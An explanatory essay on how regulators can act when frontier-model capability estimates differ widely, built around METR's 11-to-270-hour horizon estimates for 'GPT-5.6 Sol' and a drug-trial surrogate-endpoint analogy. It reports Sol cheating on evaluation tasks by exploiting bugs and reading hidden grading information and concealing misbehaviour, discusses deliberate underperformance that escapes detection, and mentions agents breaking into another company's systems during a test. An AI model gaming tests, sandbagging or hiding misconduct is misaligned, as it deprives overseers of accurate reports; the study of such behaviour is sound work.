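# Regulating AI models when capability estimates differ by a factor of ten or more

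## The decision a regulator faces

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late June 2026, customers needed US government clearance to use one such model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published three estimates of Sol's capability: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It considered none of them a robust measurement.

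Those hours come from a capability evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do. The developer may run it, or an outside evaluator, or a government. METR's test consists of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. It then gives the model a set of tools, runs it six times on every task, and has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. At the end METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which one can write as

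p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon: the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. (Put t = h and p comes out at one half.) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the best models of that time at around 110 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

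A 50% time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the human labour it would take, not how long a model can run alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They also can't be relied on for every task shorter than their horizon. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary widely by subject. In a note on the measure's limits published by METR, one of the researchers behind it puts horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

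If the estimate of 270 hours is right, a regulator could infer that Sol has about an even chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take an expert nearly seven working weeks. If the estimate of 11 hours is right, the regulator could infer the same only for tasks that take a day and a half. Neither figure measures how well Sol does at biology or whether it would help an attacker who asked.

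### From a score to an action

A score changes nothing until a rule attaches an action to it. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a rule or company policy requires stronger safeguards or bars release. (Some laws use the amount of computing power that went into training instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, depends on compute thresholds of this kind. Compute is easier to measure than capability but a looser guide to what a model can do.)

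The capability thresholds that OpenAI and METR applied to Sol come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

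Deciding from test scores whether a model has reached a capability level takes a good deal of judgement. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative" score for each in advance, which it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and may ask for deeper study. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's advice. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, because tools and prompting methods keep improving.

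This discretion can be useful. The Critical level for self-improvement is fully automated AI research, and one sign of it would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. That definition doesn't include a number of hours, so METR could conclude that Sol fell short of it without trusting any of its own three figures, because it also had other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. But a policy that relies this much on judgement only loosely constrains the company. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude that the 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation.

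Thresholds can still lead a company to act, sometimes before it has confirmed that a model meets them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cybersecurity level for Astra, its next model, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It did not announce that Astra met the threshold until 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The wording of the trigger matters because, with estimates as far apart as Sol's, a rule that applies when nobody can rule out a capability could easily lead to the opposite decision from a rule that applies when somebody has demonstrated it.

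### Two errors and their costs

A regulator can miss a danger by treating a dangerous model as safe, or raise a false alarm by treating a safe model as dangerous. Capability alone doesn't determine how dangerous a model is, because a very capable model with good safeguards may do less harm than a weaker one without them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, neither of which a time horizon measures.

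When a regulator misses a danger, the harm falls largely on people who had no part in the decision, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker has shut down. The harm can also be very large. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it most closely tracks risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

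A false alarm reduces the developer's sales and deprives everyone else of the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders and global partners as those who lose out when government controls access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the GPT-5.6 models are better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders a chance to repair their systems, though that chance may shrink as models improve. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but if it is right, a false alarm also reduces safety, because it leaves flaws open to later attackers.

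Precautions can delay training and use computing power even when the danger is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a hold on the company's largest planned run of that kind, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. The company was responding partly to Astra and partly to an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

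How much the inequality between the errors matters is easiest to see in a simple model. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, D the cost of missing the danger and F the cost of a false alarm, and assume that restriction prevents the harm entirely. Allowing release then costs pD on average and restricting it costs (1 − p)F, so restriction is the cheaper choice whenever

p > F / (F + D).

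If failing to restrict a dangerous model does a hundred times as much harm as restricting a safe one, a chance of about 1% that the model is dangerous is enough to justify restriction. The chance has to exceed 9% if the harm is only ten times as great.

People disagree sharply about that ratio and about whether a state may act on it. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter written by computer scientists, argues that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. Where a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he favours "maximin", which means choosing the policy with the best worst case, though he grants that regulation could be unjustified if it would probably do more harm than it prevented.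 His argument works best when the worst result of restricting a technology is fairly mild, and the point about cyber defenders casts doubt on that premise.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The formula also needs a value for p, and neither METR nor OpenAI published one for Sol. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. A regulator assessing Sol faces uncertainty in this sense, because it has no long record of comparable releases from which to estimate p.

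Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives reason to doubt Knight's view that the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty hardly affects conduct in a single isolated decision, where a person forms an estimate and acts on it. In one of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, because yellow is common to both options. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but the people who stood by theirs on reflection included L. J. Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice the answers violated.

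Ellsberg called the missing element ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information available. It lies between known risk and complete ignorance, and it can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the evidence conflicts. Sol is a fair example, because METR had a large set of test runs but it was unclear how to interpret them.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The book is about policy over many decades, but its definition fits a decision about Sol quite well. There is no settled model of how skill at software tasks leads to harm, and no agreement on how to weight the three estimates or how bad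 each error would be. The regulator is still not in complete ignorance, because METR had grounds for its view that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Lempert and colleagues recommend "robust" strategies for such situations, meaning strategies that do reasonably well against the alternatives across many plausible futures. They find that these are often strategies that change as information comes in.

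### Four responses

Access restriction limits a model to approved users, uses or countries. The limited preview of Sol that the US government requested in June 2026 is an example.

Delayed release holds a model back from all outside users for a period. The developer or the government can use the time to test the model further or to strengthen its safeguards.

A conditional licence lets a developer release a model, but it lapses or narrows unless the developer meets stated conditions, such as a further evaluation by a fixed date.

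Continued evaluation allows general release while testing and monitoring go on. It depends on someone noticing problems early and being able to act on them.

A regulator can combine these responses, but it has to choose before it learns which estimate of Sol was closer to the truth. It therefore needs to know how much harm each response would prevent if the high estimate is right, and how much benefit would be lost if the low estimate is right.

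It also matters which actions can be reversed. A government can widen access to a model next month, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw the model. But nobody can undo an attack, or recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it up) are free to download.

The responses also produce different information. A model that no outsider uses provides no evidence about real use, whereas OpenAI meant Sol's preview to test whether the safeguards constrain misuse while still letting legitimate users do their work.

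Finally, the regulator must consider what legal power each response needs. Roytburg and Nolan report that in early June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make OpenAI's rival Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models. With Sol, the government made a request, and OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a framework for early government access to new models, for up to 30 days before broader release, but that was also to be voluntary. Such an informal system depends on the developer's consent, and critics objected that it has no published criteria and no appeal.

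## How one model's estimate came to range from 11 to over 270 hours

METR's three estimates for Sol come from the same set of test runs, but Sol cheated in some of them, and METR scored the runs where it cheated in three different ways. Rescoring some runs wouldn't usually change an estimate by a factor of 24, but it did here because METR has very few tasks hard enough to distinguish a model with a horizon of 11 hours from one with a horizon of 270 hours.

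### From human times to a time horizon

METR tested Sol with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root, so a task that takes one engineer two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's figure instead.

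METR marks each run as a pass or a fail, so a model that passes three of six runs on a task has a success rate of 0.5 for that task.

Next METR fits the curve, which it writes as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the earlier curve in another form, with β in place of b. Because of the logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters. A task twice as long as the model's horizon has the same predicted chance of success whether that horizon is ten minutes or ten hours. A small β gives a shallow curve. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, by maximising

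Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)].

Here S is the model's success rate on a task and w is its weight, which METR sets at one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore has about as much influence as four unrelated ones.

The same fit gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR (2026) acknowledges that this estimate is not fully independent, because a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates separately, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

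Finally, METR calculates a 95% interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a new set of task families at random from the real ones, so that some families appear more than once and others drop out. It then redraws the tasks within each family and the runs within each task, and refits the curve. METR repeats this many times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

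That interval reflects chance in which tasks METR included and how the runs went. It doesn't widen to account for any error that every redraw shares, such as human times that are consistently too long, a curve with the wrong shape, or a bad rule for marking runs.

### Three ways to mark the same runs

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained hidden information about how METR would check its answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set of tools. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

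METR's standard method counts a cheating run as a failure, which gives Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR counts the same runs as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is between five and six years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure credits Sol only with tasks it solved honestly, which is what the test is meant to measure. But it may understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with solutions it never produced, although a regulator worried about computer security might reasonably treat skill at finding exploits as a capability in its own right. Discarding the cheating runs would be neutral only if Sol's tendency to cheat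 on a task were unrelated to its ability to solve it. Even then, it would waste information, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

The figures of 11 and 270 hours are rough bounds on the effect of marking, since the first gives Sol credit for none of the disputed runs and the second gives it credit for all of them. They are rough because reviewers can mark only the cheating they detect. Any cheating they missed was counted as honest success and would have raised even the lowest figure.

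The published interval for the standard estimate of 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates, 71 hours and over 270 hours. A regulator who read only the standard result might have taken 40 hours as a cautious upper limit. The interval for the 71-hour estimate narrowly excludes 11.3 hours. Both intervals are calculated correctly, but they cover only the uncertainty that remains once METR has chosen a marking rule, and the choice of rule was the largest source of uncertainty.

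### Why a few runs can matter so much

It helps to turn the formula round. If a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t, then

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose β is 0.6. This is an assumption, but METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, imply a similar slope. METR estimated about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over an hour at 80%. The table shows the estimates that different success rates on 16-hour tasks would then imply. It also covers a steeper curve and a different kind of curve, in which the model has the same chance of failing in every hour of human work, however long the task.

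| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon if β = 0.6 | If β = 1 | If the failure rate per hour is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 11 hours | 13 hours | 14 hours |
| 65% | about 45 hours | 30 hours | 26 hours |
| 85% | about 290 hours | 91 hours | 68 hours |

Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. If METR ran each one six times, it would have 30 runs at this length, and the difference between a 45% and an 85% pass rate would be 12 runs. Changing those 12 runs from fail to pass could therefore raise the estimate from about 11 hours to about 290. METR's real calculation also uses all the shorter tasks and wouldn't match these numbers exactly, but the example covers nearly the same range as the published figures for Sol.

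Converting success rates into hours stretches differences more as the success rate rises. With β at 0.6, an extra percentage point of success adds about 7% to the horizon when the model passes half the time, and about 13% when it passes 85% of the time. On that assumed slope, the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours corresponds to success rates of about 47% to 98% on 16-hour tasks. That result is vague in an ordinary way, but the conversion into hours makes the uncertainty look much more extreme.

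Running the same tasks more often would help less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of the combinations of AI model and task in METR's data, the runs either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A sixth run on a task usually gives the same result as the first five, so METR needs more long tasks. Those are expensive, because four human attempts at a 16-hour task take up to 64 hours of skilled work.

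Opus 4.6 came near the end of the scale before Sol did. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had 19 tasks of more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. A test can set only a loose upper limit on a model's ability when it has so few tasks the model cannot solve. The top of the interval is also more than twice as long as METR's longest task, which is under 30 hours.

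Opus 4.6's interval spans a factor of about 12, and Sol's spans a factor of 8 under METR's standard rule. By that rule, Sol's result was no less precise than the Opus 4.6 result METR had published four months earlier. Between the two, on 8 May 2026, METR added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The upper part of an interval therefore had little practical meaning for Mythos Preview and any stronger model. Sol's measurement had this problem as well as the cheating.

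### How large the other errors are

In a March 2026 research note, METR examined the remaining sources of error, mostly using Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the end of the scale. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source. There are about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence on the estimate. This error is often a factor of two in either direction, and the published intervals already include it.

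A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR dropped the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate. Opus 4.6 was very good at one type of task, which happened to be common among the long tasks.

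The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that METR lists as longest are disproportionately ones whose times it has overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The results suggested that horizons for frontier models should be around 30% lower, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task of more than eight hours as exactly eight hours long, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

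A later reanalysis suggests an error in the opposite direction. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, so they probably understate how long hard tasks take. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis also found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. No one has yet combined the two corrections, and it isn't obvious which would have the larger effect.

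The choice of curve matters somewhat less. METR tried eleven alternatives on Opus 4.6, and reasonable choices moved its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, mostly downwards. This is partly because the standard curve treats success on very easy tasks as almost certain. Models sometimes fail such tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and raises the estimated horizon. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. METR had also mistakenly included a penalty term in the fitting procedure, which flattened every curve slightly. Correcting this in early March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

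METR's standard curve also assumes that tasks get harder for AI models at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Their models predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures they used. The gains came largely from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the correction barely changes Sol's figure. But nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours. If it does, a horizon of 270 hours might require little more ability than one of 40.

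It is just as unclear how a model's risk of failure changes during a long task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the shape of the success curve can't settle this. Success rates fall more and more slowly as tasks get longer, from which some analysts concluded that a model becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. But a curve as shallow as the one in the example is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during a task, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Comparing repeated runs of the same task gives some extra information. For five frontier models in METR's older data, Zhao's results suggest a risk that does not fall, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Extrapolating from 16-hour tasks to 270-hour ones therefore requires an assumption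 about how the risk changes, and the table shows how much that assumption can change the estimate. At a success rate of 85%, the horizon is 290 hours on one curve and 68 on another.

A model could also hold back on purpose without disclosing it. METR would then count the result as an ordinary failure, and its estimate of the model's horizon would be too low. If holding back cut a model's success rate on 16-hour tasks from 65% to 45%, the curve with β at 0.6 would put its horizon at about 11 hours instead of 45. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, which a model would probably have to do to hold back on purpose, but it did not report that Sol held back. Holding back could not explain the gaps between Sol's three figures, because all three come from the same runs. Holding back is harder to deal with than cheating, because cheating leaves traces that a reviewer can look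 for.

Apart from hidden underperformance, none of these errors is much larger than a factor of two. The March note found that most reasonable changes to the analysis keep an estimate within its published interval. But changing how Sol's cheating was scored moved its estimate by a factor of 24.

### The trend is steadier than the level

METR's data support claims about the speed of progress much better than claims about any one model. If every human time in the test were twice what it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice what it should be, but the ratio between any two horizons would still be correct, and so would the time it takes for horizons to double. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, including those that changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

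An error that grows with task length would not cancel this way. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning its stronger engineers to its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look too slow. Testing for this would require data that METR has not released. The curve-fitting problems are also worst for the newest models, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

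As METR added models and tasks, the doubling time it measured fell from about seven months in its first paper to about four in the data available when it tested Sol. METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

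The update includes tasks far longer than any in the old set, the obvious remedy for the problem Sol exposed. The new results make the highest of Sol's three figures hard to believe. If a later OpenAI model manages tasks of about 40 hours on a test with longer tasks, it would be odd for Sol to have managed 270 in June. The comparison is loose because the two tests contain different tasks, but it suggests that counting cheating as success greatly overstated Sol's ability.

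METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from training models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, and nearly all of METR's older tasks were of that kind. The longer tasks have therefore extended METR's scale without establishing how well it applies to other kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting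 harder to measure".

There may also be a limit to how far anyone can extend it. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is very hard to divide among several people, while a project of many months can nearly always be split up. METR already refuses to count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most seven-week projects are bundles of shorter ones, a horizon of 270 hours would partly measure how well a model can plan and keep records, and the difference in capability between horizons of 40 and 270 hours might not be much larger than the difference between 10 and 40.

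The most direct challenge to the trend comes from records of real use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. The extrapolation gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the start of September. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which would be about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

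Some of this gap is expected. Real requests are messier than test tasks, and some may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. Naam also calculated the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, so it is not a METR measurement. Even so, a factor of 133 is too large to dismiss. It suggests that METR's horizons are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a model will do in an office.

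A steady past trend doesn't determine the future either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models of progress to METR's results. All four fit about equally well, but their predictions differ widely. Cotra's forecasts changed quickly for this reason. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and by early March she expected more than 100.

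### What METR concluded about Sol

METR still judged in June that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because it could not rely on any of its own figures, it used scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a leading model released four and a half months later should have a horizon of about 26 hours, which lies between METR's estimates of 11 and 71. Opus 4.6's own horizon is uncertain, though, and projecting its whole interval forward gives a range of roughly 12 to 144 hours. That range is wide, but 270 hours is still above it, which is evidence against that estimate.

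Using the trend as evidence about Sol assumes that Sol did not break suddenly from it, yet a sudden break is when a regulator would most want a warning. The evidence against such a break therefore has to come from the benchmark scores, which METR did not publish with its evaluation. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before it appeared, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

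Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI had caught such incidents internally and told METR about them. This gave METR some further reassurance that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

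The results from November support METR's judgement on the Critical threshold. Fully automated research would require a model to choose good questions and design good tests, and five months after the evaluation of Sol, METR's staff had not yet seen a model design an evaluation they could use. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from the same month, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That is well below the fivefold speed-up, sustained for several months, that OpenAI lists as a sign of the Critical level.

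## When a surrogate measure can stand in for the outcome

The US government wanted to know how much damage Sol might do. Even if METR had measured Sol's time horizon exactly, the government would have learned only how long a software task Sol could complete. Drug regulators often face a similar problem. They want to know whether a drug keeps people alive, but researchers may need years and thousands of patients to find out. Many trials therefore use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers can get sooner and use in place of the outcome that matters. For example, they may measure tumour shrinkage instead of survival, or blood pressure instead of strokes.

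A trial needs far fewer patients when it measures a surrogate instead of the outcome. Suppose 4% of untreated patients die within a year and a drug would cut that to 3%. Researchers need roughly 5,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a fall in blood pressure of half a standard deviation, they need about 63 in each group.

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes several ways a surrogate can fail to stand in for the outcome. The surrogate may be a symptom of the disease and not a cause of death, so changing it doesn't prevent death. The disease may kill in several ways, and the drug may block only one of them. Or the drug may have harmful effects that the surrogate doesn't reflect.

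### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Patients with more extra beats also died more often. Drugs could suppress the extra beats. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study in which one intravenous dose of flecainide suppressed every extra beat in all 35 patients for between an hour and a day.

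The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled people who had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients whose extra beats fell sharply went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or to a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure. Of these patients, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo.

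The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, after an average of ten months. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, counted 63 deaths on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until they found excess deaths with it as well, in the first two weeks of treatment.

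All three drugs block the channels that carry sodium into heart cells, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains. This slows the heart's electrical signal. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scar tissue and a continuing shortage of blood in the patients' hearts. In such a heart, a slower signal can set off a fatal rhythm even when the drug suppresses the extra beats.

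An earlier and much smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had contained a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines that trial, which involved 95 people with suspected heart attacks. After six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, against 1 of the 47 on placebo. Yet the investigators concluded that lorcainide treated arrhythmia effectively, because only 8% of the lorcainide patients they could still examine had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% on placebo. This comparison included only survivors, so a drug that killed the patients most prone to arrhythmia would have produced the same result.

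Doctors then arguably drew too broad a lesson from CAST. Both reviews of flecainide criticise guidelines for extending the warning to other forms of heart disease without data from patients who had them. If they are right, evidence against a surrogate depends on which patients were studied, just as evidence for it does.

### How statisticians test a surrogate

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the standard definition. A surrogate is valid if a test for no effect of the treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. To check this, he proposed that the treatment must affect the surrogate, that it must affect the true outcome, and that the surrogate must predict the true outcome. He added a much stronger condition, which one can write as

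f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In words, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had should add nothing to the prediction. All of the treatment's effect has to run through the surrogate.

The surrogate in CAST, extra heartbeats, failed this last condition. Untreated patients with fewer extra beats tended to live longer, and the drugs reduced extra beats. If the drugs had affected survival only in this way, the patients taking them would have lived longer.

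Suppose 10% of untreated patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of those with few. If the two groups are the same size, 7.5% of all untreated patients die. A drug that leaves every patient with few extra heartbeats should lower deaths to 5%, but if it also kills 6% of patients in another way, deaths rise to 11%. A study of untreated patients, however large, would only confirm that frequent extra heartbeats predict death.

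Prentice's strongest condition is very hard to establish because researchers must show that there is no leftover effect. That requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. In *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) therefore separated the correlation within patients (whether people with better surrogate results live longer) from the correlation across trials (whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more). A regulator judging a new drug needs the correlation across trials. To estimate it, a statistician plots each past trial as a point, with the effect on the surrogate on one axis and the effect on the true outcome on the other, and fits a line.

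The line fitted to past trials also shows the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true outcome with 95% confidence, which Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) called the surrogate threshold effect. Suppose that, in past cancer trials, the number of lives saved per 100 patients was about 0.3x − 1, where x is the number of extra patients per 100 whose tumours shrank, and that 95% of trials fell within two lives of the line. A new treatment would then have to shrink tumours in more than 10 extra patients per 100 to predict that it saves lives, because only above that point is 0.3x − 3, the lower limit of the prediction, greater than zero.

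| Extra patients per 100 whose tumours shrink | Predicted lives saved per 100 | 95% range for a new trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 to 7 |

The threshold here is 10 extra patients whose tumours shrink. A drug that shrinks tumours in only five extra patients might well increase deaths. If the results of past trials had fallen within five lives of the line instead of two, the threshold would be 20. If the line were flat, no amount of shrinkage would be enough to predict that a drug saves lives.

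### From a score to real work

For AI models, the closest equivalent to a treatment is replacing one model with another. The score is the surrogate and harm is the outcome. Prentice's strongest condition would then require any two models with the same score to be equally dangerous. A surrogate threshold effect would be the smallest rise in score that reliably predicts more harm.

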